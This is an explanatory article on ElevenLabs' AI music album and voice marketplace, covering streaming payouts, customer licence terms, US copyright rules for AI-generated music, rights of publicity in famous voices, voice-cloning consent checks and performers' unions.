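Minnelli's Facebook post about the song also promoted ElevenLabs. Coleman quotes the post, in which she called the company "a Six Billion Dollar techno behemoth" that "does amazing things" and praised the actor Matthew McConaughey as smart for investing early. A contract could have required the post, but she could also have written it out of enthusiasm. Much of it defends her against critics, which a marketing department would not usually plan.

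### What a million streams would pay

Spotify sets aside roughly two-thirds of its revenue for rights holders and divides it mainly by their share of streams, so the amount paid per stream changes over time and differs between countries. Recent estimates have mostly put the payment for a recording at $3,000 to $5,000 per million streams. The example below uses $4,000.

Independent artists generally need a distributor to get their music onto Spotify. Some distributors charge a flat fee, often $20 to $50 a year, and let the artist keep all the royalties. Others take a commission. At CD Baby's longtime rate of 9 percent, the distributor would take $360 of $4,000 in royalties, leaving the artist $3,640. "All streaming revenue" therefore means what remains after Spotify and the distributor take their shares.

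The composition earns money separately. If compositions get a quarter of the total and recordings the rest, a million streams would bring the songwriters about $1,300 more, paid through publishers and collecting societies. An artist who wrote and recorded the whole song could earn about $5,000 after the distributor's commission.

Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months. At the rate used here, 1,000 streams are worth $4, so an artist would lose less than $4 a year on a track that missed the threshold.

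A million streams is only a round number, since coverage of the album doesn't give play counts for its tracks. Angelbaby had more than 400,000 monthly listeners on Spotify when the album came out. If each had played the new song once, the recording would have earned about $1,600. That assumption is generous, because Spotify's monthly listeners include people who play any of an artist's songs.

Even if all thirteen tracks had reached a million streams each, the recordings would have earned about $52,000 in total. ElevenLabs raised $500 million two weeks after the release, so it gave up almost nothing by leaving that revenue to the artists. A participation fee could easily have mattered more to the artists. A fee of $100,000, for example, would equal the revenue from 25 million streams.

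The promotional value to ElevenLabs is harder to estimate. Minnelli's post appeared on a Facebook page with nearly 400,000 followers. If all of them had seen it, then at an advertising rate of $10 per thousand views the post would have been worth $4,000, as much as a million streams of her recording. The real figure is probably lower, because Facebook shows most posts to only some of a page's followers. But NBC News, The Verge, Forbes and Mashable also covered the album, and most of their reports covered the company's products as much as the songs. The publicity was therefore probably worth more to ElevenLabs than the streaming revenue was to most of the artists.

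ElevenLabs was valued at $6.6 billion in an employee share sale in autumn 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide, and at $11 billion in the February round. The album shouldn't get credit for this increase. Forbes had already mentioned the $11 billion figure on the day the album came out, in an article that BitcoinEthereumNews reposted, so investors had evidently been discussing that price before they could see how the public received the songs.

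### What ordinary customers get

Anyone who uses Eleven Music accepts the company's Music Terms, unless they have signed a separate agreement. In the version dated 9 October 2026, ElevenLabs tells customers that "as between you and ElevenLabs, you retain any and all rights" in what they generate. The terms don't give ElevenLabs a share of streaming income, so customers whose plans allow streaming releases can keep all of it. This version is almost nine months newer than the album, so customers in January may have had worse terms than the album artists did.

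Customers' rights to use the music depend on their plan.

| Plan | Open to | Minutes generated per month | Minutes downloaded per month | Streaming release | Film, TV and radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Individuals | 11 | None | No | No |
| Starter | Individuals | 17 | 30 | No | No |
| Creator | Individuals | 62 | 250 | Yes | No |
| Pro | Individuals | 304 | 500 | Yes | No |
| Scale | Individuals and organisations with fewer than 10 employees | 1,100 | 1,500 | Yes | No |
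| Business | Individuals and organisations with fewer than 50 employees | 4,800 | 4,000 | Yes | No |
| Enterprise Music Lite | Anyone | Custom | Custom | Yes | No |
| Enterprise Music | Anyone | Custom | Custom | Yes | Yes |

A songwriter who wants to put a generated song on Spotify therefore needs at least the Creator plan. Its 62 minutes are enough for about twenty attempts at a three-minute song. High-quality downloads, which ElevenLabs defines as lossless WAV files or MP3s at 192 kilobits per second, require the Pro plan.

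The restriction on film, television and radio is more serious for a working musician. On any plan below Enterprise Music, Demitri Lerios, who composes for film and television, couldn't place a generated piece in either, and Minnelli couldn't have her song played on the radio. ElevenLabs promised the album artists "full" commercial rights, which is hard to reconcile with these limits, so the artists probably had a separate agreement with broader rights. If they were on ordinary plans with similar limits, the promise was exaggerated.

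The same plans exclude most commercial video games. ElevenLabs allows a game that has earned less than $500,000 if its developer's games earned less than $1 million combined in the last financial year. If a game exceeds these limits, the developer must move to a plan that covers it within 60 days or stop using the music. Copies already distributed can keep the music.

Customers on every plan below the two enterprise ones also can't compile generated tracks into a library for other people to download or license, but they can publish tracks on ElevenLabs' Music Marketplace. Music Business Worldwide's *Having paid 11m to voice creators to date, ElevenLabs launches Music Marketplace* reports that a track's creator earns money when a paying subscriber uses it, for instance in a video or a remix.

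Changing plans can also change a customer's rights. Someone who upgrades from Free to Creator can release songs already in the account. After a downgrade or cancellation, each song stays under the terms of the plan it was made on. A songwriter could therefore subscribe to Creator for one month, generate an album and keep it on Spotify after cancelling. A song made on the free plan and released after an upgrade is riskier, because the rule, read literally, would put it back under the free plan's terms when the subscription ended, which forbid releasing it on streaming services.

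ElevenLabs can change the Music Terms, but it must normally give 30 days' notice before reducing customers' rights, and changes apply only from then on. Customers are responsible for following each streaming service's rules on disclosing AI-generated music.

### Why ownership by contract is not copyright

Sophia Noel of ElevenLabs told NBC News that users who create music with the service "own that entirely". In its Music Terms, the company promises ownership only "as between you and ElevenLabs", so ElevenLabs won't claim the customer's song, but the customer may have no rights against anyone else.

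Copyright, unlike a contract, applies to everyone, so the owner of a song can stop strangers from copying it or charge them for permission. It comes from legislation, so two parties can transfer an existing copyright by contract but can't create one. If the law recognises no copyright in a generated track, ElevenLabs has none to transfer to the customer.

If a stranger puts an ElevenLabs customer's track in an advertisement without asking, the customer needs a copyright in the track to bring an infringement claim, because the customer's agreement with ElevenLabs doesn't bind the stranger. Spotify can still pay royalties on a track without copyright, because it pays under its agreement with whoever supplied the recording. The artist can then earn money from the track but can't use copyright to stop others from releasing the same music.

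### The Copyright Office and the courts

In the United States, authors normally have to apply to register a work before they can sue over it. The U.S. Copyright Office, which handles registration, concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that copyright protects a human author's contributions to a work even if the work also includes AI-generated material. Copyright doesn't protect material that is purely AI-generated or over which a person had too little creative control. The Office decides each case on its facts, but it concluded that prompts alone don't give enough control with current technology.

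The US Copyright Office prompted an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the image included everything in the prompt, but the software also determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added an out-of-place human hand. The Office concluded that the person writing a prompt supplies ideas and the system determines how they are expressed.

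Eleven Music fills gaps in much the same way, as with the chopped voice sample it added to the video game track.

The Office takes the same view when a user keeps revising and resubmitting a prompt until the output is acceptable, which it compared to "re-rolling the dice". It left open the possibility that future systems could give users enough control through prompts alone.

If people feed their own work into the system and it remains recognisable in the output, copyright still covers that part. The artist Kris Kashtanova, for example, registered an image generated from a hand-drawn illustration after disclaiming the elements the software had added. Copyright can also cover creative editing or a creative arrangement of generated pieces. Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Office, said in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that creativity expressed through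 AI "continues to enjoy protection".

The courts have settled only the extreme case, in which an AI system is named as the sole author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image this way. A district court ruled against him in August 2023, and Judge Beryl Howell called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright", according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) reports. The appeals court's ruling therefore stands, but it is not a Supreme Court precedent.

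Thaler claimed no human contribution, so the appeals court didn't have to decide how much copyright requires. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026) describes Jason Allen's case in Colorado, where that question is central. Allen made an image with more than 600 prompts to the image generator Midjourney, then edited it in Photoshop. He argues that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the result, so the Copyright Office shouldn't demand precise control from people who use AI.

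The government replied in January 2026 that Midjourney had made the expressive choices. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its lawyers wrote that Allen had only "modestly revised" a machine-made image that nobody could copyright. They also argued that he could have registered his own edits if he had agreed to disclaim the rest. The question still seems to be open. The court had not ruled by May 2026, according to IP & Media Law Updates, and the Artificial Inventor Project's page *Allen v Perlmutter* lists filings up to January 2026 but no ruling.

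Ankit Sahni, who sued in May 2026, may have a stronger argument. He gave an AI tool his own photograph of a sunset and told it to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. A musician who uploads a demo and has a model rework it while keeping the original tune would be in a similar position. If either man wins, the court might only require the Office to examine such works more closely, without ruling that they are protected.

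### Minnelli's speech, Falvey's song and a track made from prompts

If Minnelli's account of her vocals is accurate, copyright should cover the recording of her voice, because a performer's delivery counts as human authorship. Another singer could probably still shout her line "All eyes on you" over a different beat, because US copyright law doesn't protect titles or short phrases. Copyright in a recording also doesn't cover imitations, so an impressionist could copy her delivery without infringing it, though other laws protect famous voices.

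Copyright in the dance backing is much less secure. If the backing came from prompts alone, someone who obtained it without Minnelli's voice could reuse it freely under the Office's rules. A producer who substantially edited it, or cut and arranged several generated passages, might have copyright in those edits or that arrangement. The way Minnelli's lines were placed over the music might also qualify if it was creative enough. No one has published enough about the production to judge.

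Emily Falvey has a stronger claim because she wrote a song over her generated backing. Her melody and lyrics would be a composition in their own right, and anyone recording a cover would need a licence. If she also sang, copyright would cover her recorded vocal too. The backing would remain unprotected, but that wouldn't affect the rest. The TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office* quotes the Office's example of a film with AI-generated special effects. The film is copyrightable even if the effects alone are not.

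HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) notes that the Office also accepts AI as a "brainstorming tool", for example for song ideas. That would fully describe Falvey's use of AI only if she had replaced the AI-generated backing with new music before release. If the backing is still on the finished track, she would need to disclaim it when registering the recording. Registering such works is now fairly routine. Schliep (2026), in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*, reported that by April the Office had issued more than 6,000 registrations for works that combine human and AI-generated material.

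Falvey may also earn more per stream because she used a model. Songwriters often give a human producer who supplies the backing a share of the composition, commonly half. On a million streams, that would be about $650 of the $1,300. Eleven Music can't be an author and ElevenLabs claims no share, so Falvey could keep the full $1,300 if she wrote the song alone.

A track made only from prompts would probably have no US copyright in either the composition or the recording. Universal Music told the Copyright Office that a person who writes a prompt is no more an author than someone who asks a musician friend to "write me a pretty love song in a major key" (Complete Music Update, 2025). The comparison fits a one-line request better than a long series of detailed instructions, but the Office rejected some commenters' argument that very detailed prompts should be enough. Unless a court rules otherwise,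 specifying styles or section lengths in more detail in a composition plan is unlikely to make the track copyrightable.

Users who wrote their own lyrics would have a stronger claim to copyright, because their writing remains recognisable in the song. If King Willonius wrote the words for his track and had a model perform them, as he did with "BBL Drizzy", he would have copyright in the words but probably not in the tune or the recording.

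Michael Feinstein's account of choosing among the model's options is closer to the limit of what counts as authorship. If he and Bobby Day only picked the best of several finished tracks, the Copyright Office wouldn't treat them as that track's authors, because it rejected the idea that adopting an output is enough to make someone its author. They would have a better claim if they combined parts of different versions or added music of their own.

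The text of Garfunkel's "Authorship" comes from his memoir and is under copyright however the track was made. If he read it himself, copyright should also cover the recording of his reading. If ElevenLabs generated the voice, the recorded performance probably wouldn't be protected.

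## How the Iconic Marketplace licenses famous voices

An advertiser that wants Art Garfunkel's voice needs his permission, even if nobody owns a copyright in the audio a model produces. Companies can request permission through the Iconic Marketplace, which opened with 28 voices on 11 November 2025. In the album's press release, ElevenLabs said companies could also ask for an artist's style or "musical identity", though its catalogue still describes only speech.

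### Who is in the catalogue

Michael Caine was the main attraction at the launch and one of four living people on the list. ElevenLabs offered his voice to companies through the marketplace and to ordinary users through its reading app ElevenReader, where it can narrate books, articles and PDFs. CTech's *From resistance to adoption* called him the first film icon of his stature to turn his voice into a "purchasable digital asset".

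The 24 dead people on the list could not agree to this or record anything new. Weatherbed reports in *ElevenLabs’ new AI marketplace lets brands use famous voices for ads* that ElevenLabs cloned some of the voices and built others using historical or archive audio as a reference. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices* puts Mark Twain, Thomas Edison and Alan Turing in the archive group. This is plausible for Edison, who left several recordings. But no recording of Twain or Turing is known to survive, so ElevenLabs must have approximated their voices from something else, such as written descriptions or speakers with a similar accent.

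Matthew McConaughey is an investor in ElevenLabs and a customer, and uses its software to make a Spanish audio edition of his newsletter in his own voice. ElevenLabs announced his involvement on the same day as the marketplace, so he is easy to mistake for a participant. The Next Web's *ElevenLabs is bringing Stan Lee back from the dead* named him among the marketplace's voices in 2026, but he was not on the launch list or in the catalogue a year later.

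| Voices | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | 4 | 4 |
| Dead people | 24 | 22 |
| Fictional characters | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 28 | 39 |

All of the growth came from the toymaker Hasbro's characters, while the number of real people fell by two. Among the living, Liza Minnelli and the athlete Al Joyner have left, and Michael Feinstein and the actor David Hasselhoff have joined. Caine's presence has not yet brought in many other living stars.

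Axios' *Hasbro to license AI versions of Mr. Potato Head, other characters* (2026) reported that Hasbro had set up a unit called Sixth Wall to license its characters to other companies, for uses such as greeting shoppers or entertaining callers on hold. Hasbro isn't aiming the AI versions at children under 13. ElevenLabs wrote that the voices come from archive material and new studio recordings, and that some of the original actors took part, including Frank Welker, who has voiced the Transformers villain Megatron since 1984. Characters from the board game Clue, such as Colonel Mustard, have no definitive voice, so actors created new voices for them.

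### From a request to finished audio

A science museum that wants the physicist Richard Feynman's voice for an audio guide, for example, can find it in the catalogue and send a request through ElevenLabs' website. The request describes the format, purpose, audience and intended use. Studios, agencies and independent creators can also send requests.

Whoever controls Feynman's rights then reviews the request and can refuse it. ElevenLabs lists the project's content, "brand fit" and the talent's availability as possible considerations. Feynman died in 1988, but availability could still matter if the rights holder has promised someone else exclusive use.

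If the rights holder agrees, the two sides negotiate a licence covering the permitted uses, territory and duration. The museum might get the right to play the voice inside its building for three years, but not to use it in a television advertisement for the exhibition. Both sides must sign before anyone generates audio, according to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices*. ElevenLabs warns that some approvals take several weeks or longer.

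ElevenLabs' text-to-speech software then turns the museum's script into audio. The deal seems to determine who operates the software. ElevenLabs tells customers in one answer on its website that they can generate the speech themselves, and in another that the company "may facilitate the project". A museum that makes its own audio could change the script after the rights holder approves it, unless the licence requires the museum to submit the final version.

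ElevenLabs offers customers "full creative control" over the performance, and in the album's press release it also offered artists "creative control". A licence could reconcile the two by giving the rights holder final say over the script and the customer final say over the delivery. But ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have published a standard contract, so it isn't clear how it usually divides control.

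The estates had a cruder safeguard in 2024, when ElevenLabs first put Judy Garland's voice in its reading app. Playbill's *Your Next Audio Book Might Be Read by Judy Garland* reported that the app wouldn't read swear words or other inappropriate text in the celebrity voices. Such a filter can screen every page a listener uploads, but it can't determine whether Garland would have wanted to advertise a casino, a decision the marketplace leaves to her estate.

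### Prices and known uses

ElevenLabs doesn't publish prices for the voices. The rights holder and the customer apparently negotiate the fee, and ElevenLabs hasn't disclosed what share it takes or whether it charges separately for making the audio. The Decoder wrote that the company handles licensing agreements "to ensure fair pay", but outsiders can't check this because no fees are public.

ElevenLabs' launch announcement mentioned $11 million in "creator rewards", but the company paid that money through its Voice Library, a separate collection of more than 10,000 voices, so the figure doesn't show what Caine earns. The payments average about $1,100 per voice over the library's whole life, and they are probably spread very unevenly.

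It is also hard to tell how much business the marketplace does. On its catalogue page, ElevenLabs lists film narration, advertising, games and audiobooks as possible uses, but names no customer that has licensed a voice. The projects it has publicised most are its own. In May 2026 it added the voice of the late Marvel writer Stan Lee and announced a book club in ElevenReader, starting with *Treasure Island* in June. The Next Web reported that the company planned one title a month for a year, all out of copyright. Outside companies may well have licensed voices without publicising it.

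Lee's case also shows that a voice in the catalogue may not be available for every use. In 2022 Stan Lee Universe, the joint venture that controls his rights, signed a 20-year deal giving Marvel exclusive use of his voice in future films, television productions and Disney theme parks. Read literally, the deal rules out two of the uses ElevenLabs advertises for the marketplace.

### The right in a voice

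A living star on the marketplace licenses a right of publicity, which is the right to stop others from using one's identity commercially without permission. In the United States, this right comes mainly from state law. It covers a recognisable voice whatever the words are, whereas copyright covers a particular song or recording.

In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial, but she declined. The agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her on "Do You Want to Dance", a song Midler had recorded. It had permission from the song's copyright owner and didn't use Midler's recording, so it infringed no copyright. In Midler's case against Ford, a federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that she could still sue, because the agency had deliberately imitated a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product.

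| Audio in a US advertisement | Whose permission it would normally need |
|---|---|
| New words in Judy Garland's cloned voice | Her estate |
| The same clone singing "Over the Rainbow" | Her estate and the song's publisher |
| Garland's own recording of the song | The record company, the publisher and perhaps her estate |
| New words in Megatron's voice | Hasbro |

Rights in a dead person's voice are less certain, because they vary from state to state. They last for 70 years after death in California and 100 in Indiana. Twain died in 1910, so both terms had ended before the marketplace opened. A company that licensed his voice might have been paying mainly for the finished audio and the use of his name as a trademark. Edison died in 1931, so his rights could have expired under California's rule but not under Indiana's.

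Some states have updated their laws for AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 imposes civil and criminal penalties for unauthorised synthetic voices. Its definition of a voice covers any sound that people can readily attribute to a particular person, including a simulation, which is broader than the biometric identifier CTech described. Even very famous singers still seem to find the protection inadequate. In July, Caddy (2026) reported on Swift's efforts in *Taylor Swift is trying to protect her voice from AI*.

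Hasbro's characters involve different rights, since a fictional character like Megatron has no right of publicity. Hasbro controls the character through copyright and trademarks, while Welker has rights in his own voice, which he presumably licensed to the company. ElevenLabs says Hasbro reviews every deal but doesn't mention a veto for the actors. Hasbro's chief executive told Axios that voice talent would get "a meaningful seat at the table", which may or may not include a veto.

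### From voices to "musical identity"

ElevenLabs initially presented the marketplace as a place to license voices. In the album's press release, it widened the offer to "an artist's voice, style, or musical identity", but did not define "style" or "musical identity". It may have meant a version of Eleven Music adapted to one artist's recordings, so that an advertiser could order a new song in that artist's style.

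Licensing a musical style would be legally stranger than licensing a voice, because nobody owns a style. Anyone may write a gentle folk song with close two-part harmonies, as long as it doesn't copy a particular song or imitate a particular singer. Art Garfunkel could offer his name, his voice and a promise not to sue. But Paul Simon wrote most of the duo's songs, and their record company controls the recordings. ElevenLabs would need the label's permission as well as Garfunkel's to adapt a model to "The Sound of Silence".

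There is little sign that the wider offer became a product. In November 2026, ElevenLabs still described marketplace licences only in terms of text to speech. The closest thing to a musical identity is a pair of music filters, Superhero Swells and Retro Hero Fanfare, that came with the Stan Lee deal. Lee wasn't a musician, and any ElevenLabs user can apply the filters without a licence.

ElevenLabs also contradicted itself about the album's artists, writing in its press release that several "will also join" the marketplace and in its website post that several "are on" it. Both statements were partly true. Minnelli and Garfunkel had been there since the launch, and Feinstein joined later, by October 2026 at the latest. None of the other ten acts was in the catalogue that November, though one could have joined and left before then. With Minnelli gone from the marketplace, two of the album's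 artists had voices there, the same number as before the album came out.

### Consent checks and watermarks

The marketplace's approval process covers only the voices in its catalogue. ElevenLabs also sells the general public a cloning tool, which had a much weaker check in early 2025.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The investigators used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee, according to IT Brew (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the legal right to clone the voice.

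The remaining two companies required a little more. Descript made the user record a consent statement. Resemble AI required a live recording, which the investigators bypassed by playing a clip from a computer. NBC Miami counted Resemble AI's safeguard as a failure too, which is why some reports say that four companies had inadequate safeguards and others say five.

Consumer Reports tested how easy misuse would be, so its results don't show how common misuse is. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a clone, which was a modest advantage because a card payment can help identify a fraudster. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account.

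Still, the museum might wait weeks for permission to use Feynman's voice through the marketplace, while someone with a colleague's voicemail could tick a box and clone the colleague's voice. PYMNTS argued that licensing does nothing for people outside the marketplace, whose voices are "still on [their] own". That is right, but PYMNTS was writing about cloning technology in general. ElevenLabs itself sells both the licensed voices and a tool that anyone can use to make unlicensed ones.

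ElevenLabs answers such criticism by saying that its professional cloning verifies the speaker and that its output carries a watermark. The user has to read a text aloud, and software compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. This is a real check, but an impostor has no reason to choose professional cloning. ElevenLabs also tries to block clones of some well-known people, which helps Caine more than it helps the colleague.

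The watermark is useful mainly after the harm is done. An investigator can test whether ElevenLabs' software made a fake recording of a politician that is spreading online, but a father who hears his daughter's voice on the phone asking for money can't run that test before he answers her. This kind of mark also doesn't prove consent, because an approved advertisement and a fraudulent call could both carry it. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reported that ElevenLabs was also working with Reality Defender, which makes deepfake detection software. According to NBC Miami, such software often has trouble telling real voices from synthetic ones.

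Consumer Reports wants companies to run checks before they clone a voice. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, it said many companies had skipped basic precautions such as making users read out a consent script and collecting identifying information about customers. Grace Gedye, who wrote its report on the six companies, told Claburn that some of their products may already violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

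ElevenLabs may have tightened its checks since then. In November 2025, CTech wrote that the company had introduced voice ownership verification, strict consent procedures and automatic detection of users who upload someone else's voice. It linked the changes to public pressure and to a lawsuit, since settled, in which two voice actors alleged that ElevenLabs had cloned their voices and offered them as "Adam" and "Bella". CTech doesn't specify which tools the new checks cover. If they cover the cheap tool, the tick-box finding is out of date, but nobody seems to have repeated the test.

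### What the performers' unions want

SAG-AFTRA, the main US actors' union, accepts voice licensing on certain conditions. Its agreement with Narrativ, a marketplace for voice replicas in audio advertisements, gives performers control over every use. According to SAG-AFTRA, a brand's offer must identify the product, and the performer reviews the offer first. The union also reached an agreement with Ethovox, a voice AI company that voice actors own and manage. In SAG-AFTRA's announcement, Ethovox's chief executive, Cissy Jones, said that artists should be paid for contributing to AI and keep control of their voice data.

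The Iconic Marketplace offers similar approval of each project, but SAG-AFTRA doesn't appear to have an agreement with ElevenLabs that would hold the company to it. The lack of one probably matters little to Caine, who can pay an agent to negotiate, but it would matter more to a lesser-known performer with no way of knowing what a fair fee is.

A famous person's consent doesn't help the people who would otherwise have done the work. If a museum licenses Feynman's voice, his estate earns the fee, and a working narrator may lose a job without being asked to agree. PYMNTS raised this problem but didn't resolve it. How much work narrators lose depends partly on price, since a museum that could hire a good narrator for less might choose Feynman only when his name was worth the difference.

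SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract goes a little further by requiring producers to show that an AI performer brings "significant additional value" over a human performer or that person's existing digital replica, according to RedShark News (2026). The union expects the rule, which comes with an arbitration clause, to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. The rule may not apply to much of the marketplace, because it binds only producers who work under the contract, which a museum probably doesn't. A licensed replica of a real person's voice also may not count as an AI performer.

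British performers have weaker legal protection because the UK has no general right of publicity. A star there usually has to show that the public would wrongly believe he or she had endorsed the product. UKTN (2024) reported that Equity, the British performers' union, had held "introductory conversations" with ElevenLabs and similar companies by February 2024. Morning Star's *Creatives need a ‘regime of personality rights’ to protect them against AI* reports that the union's annual conference has since called for "a regime of personality rights" so that performers can better protect and license their voices and images.
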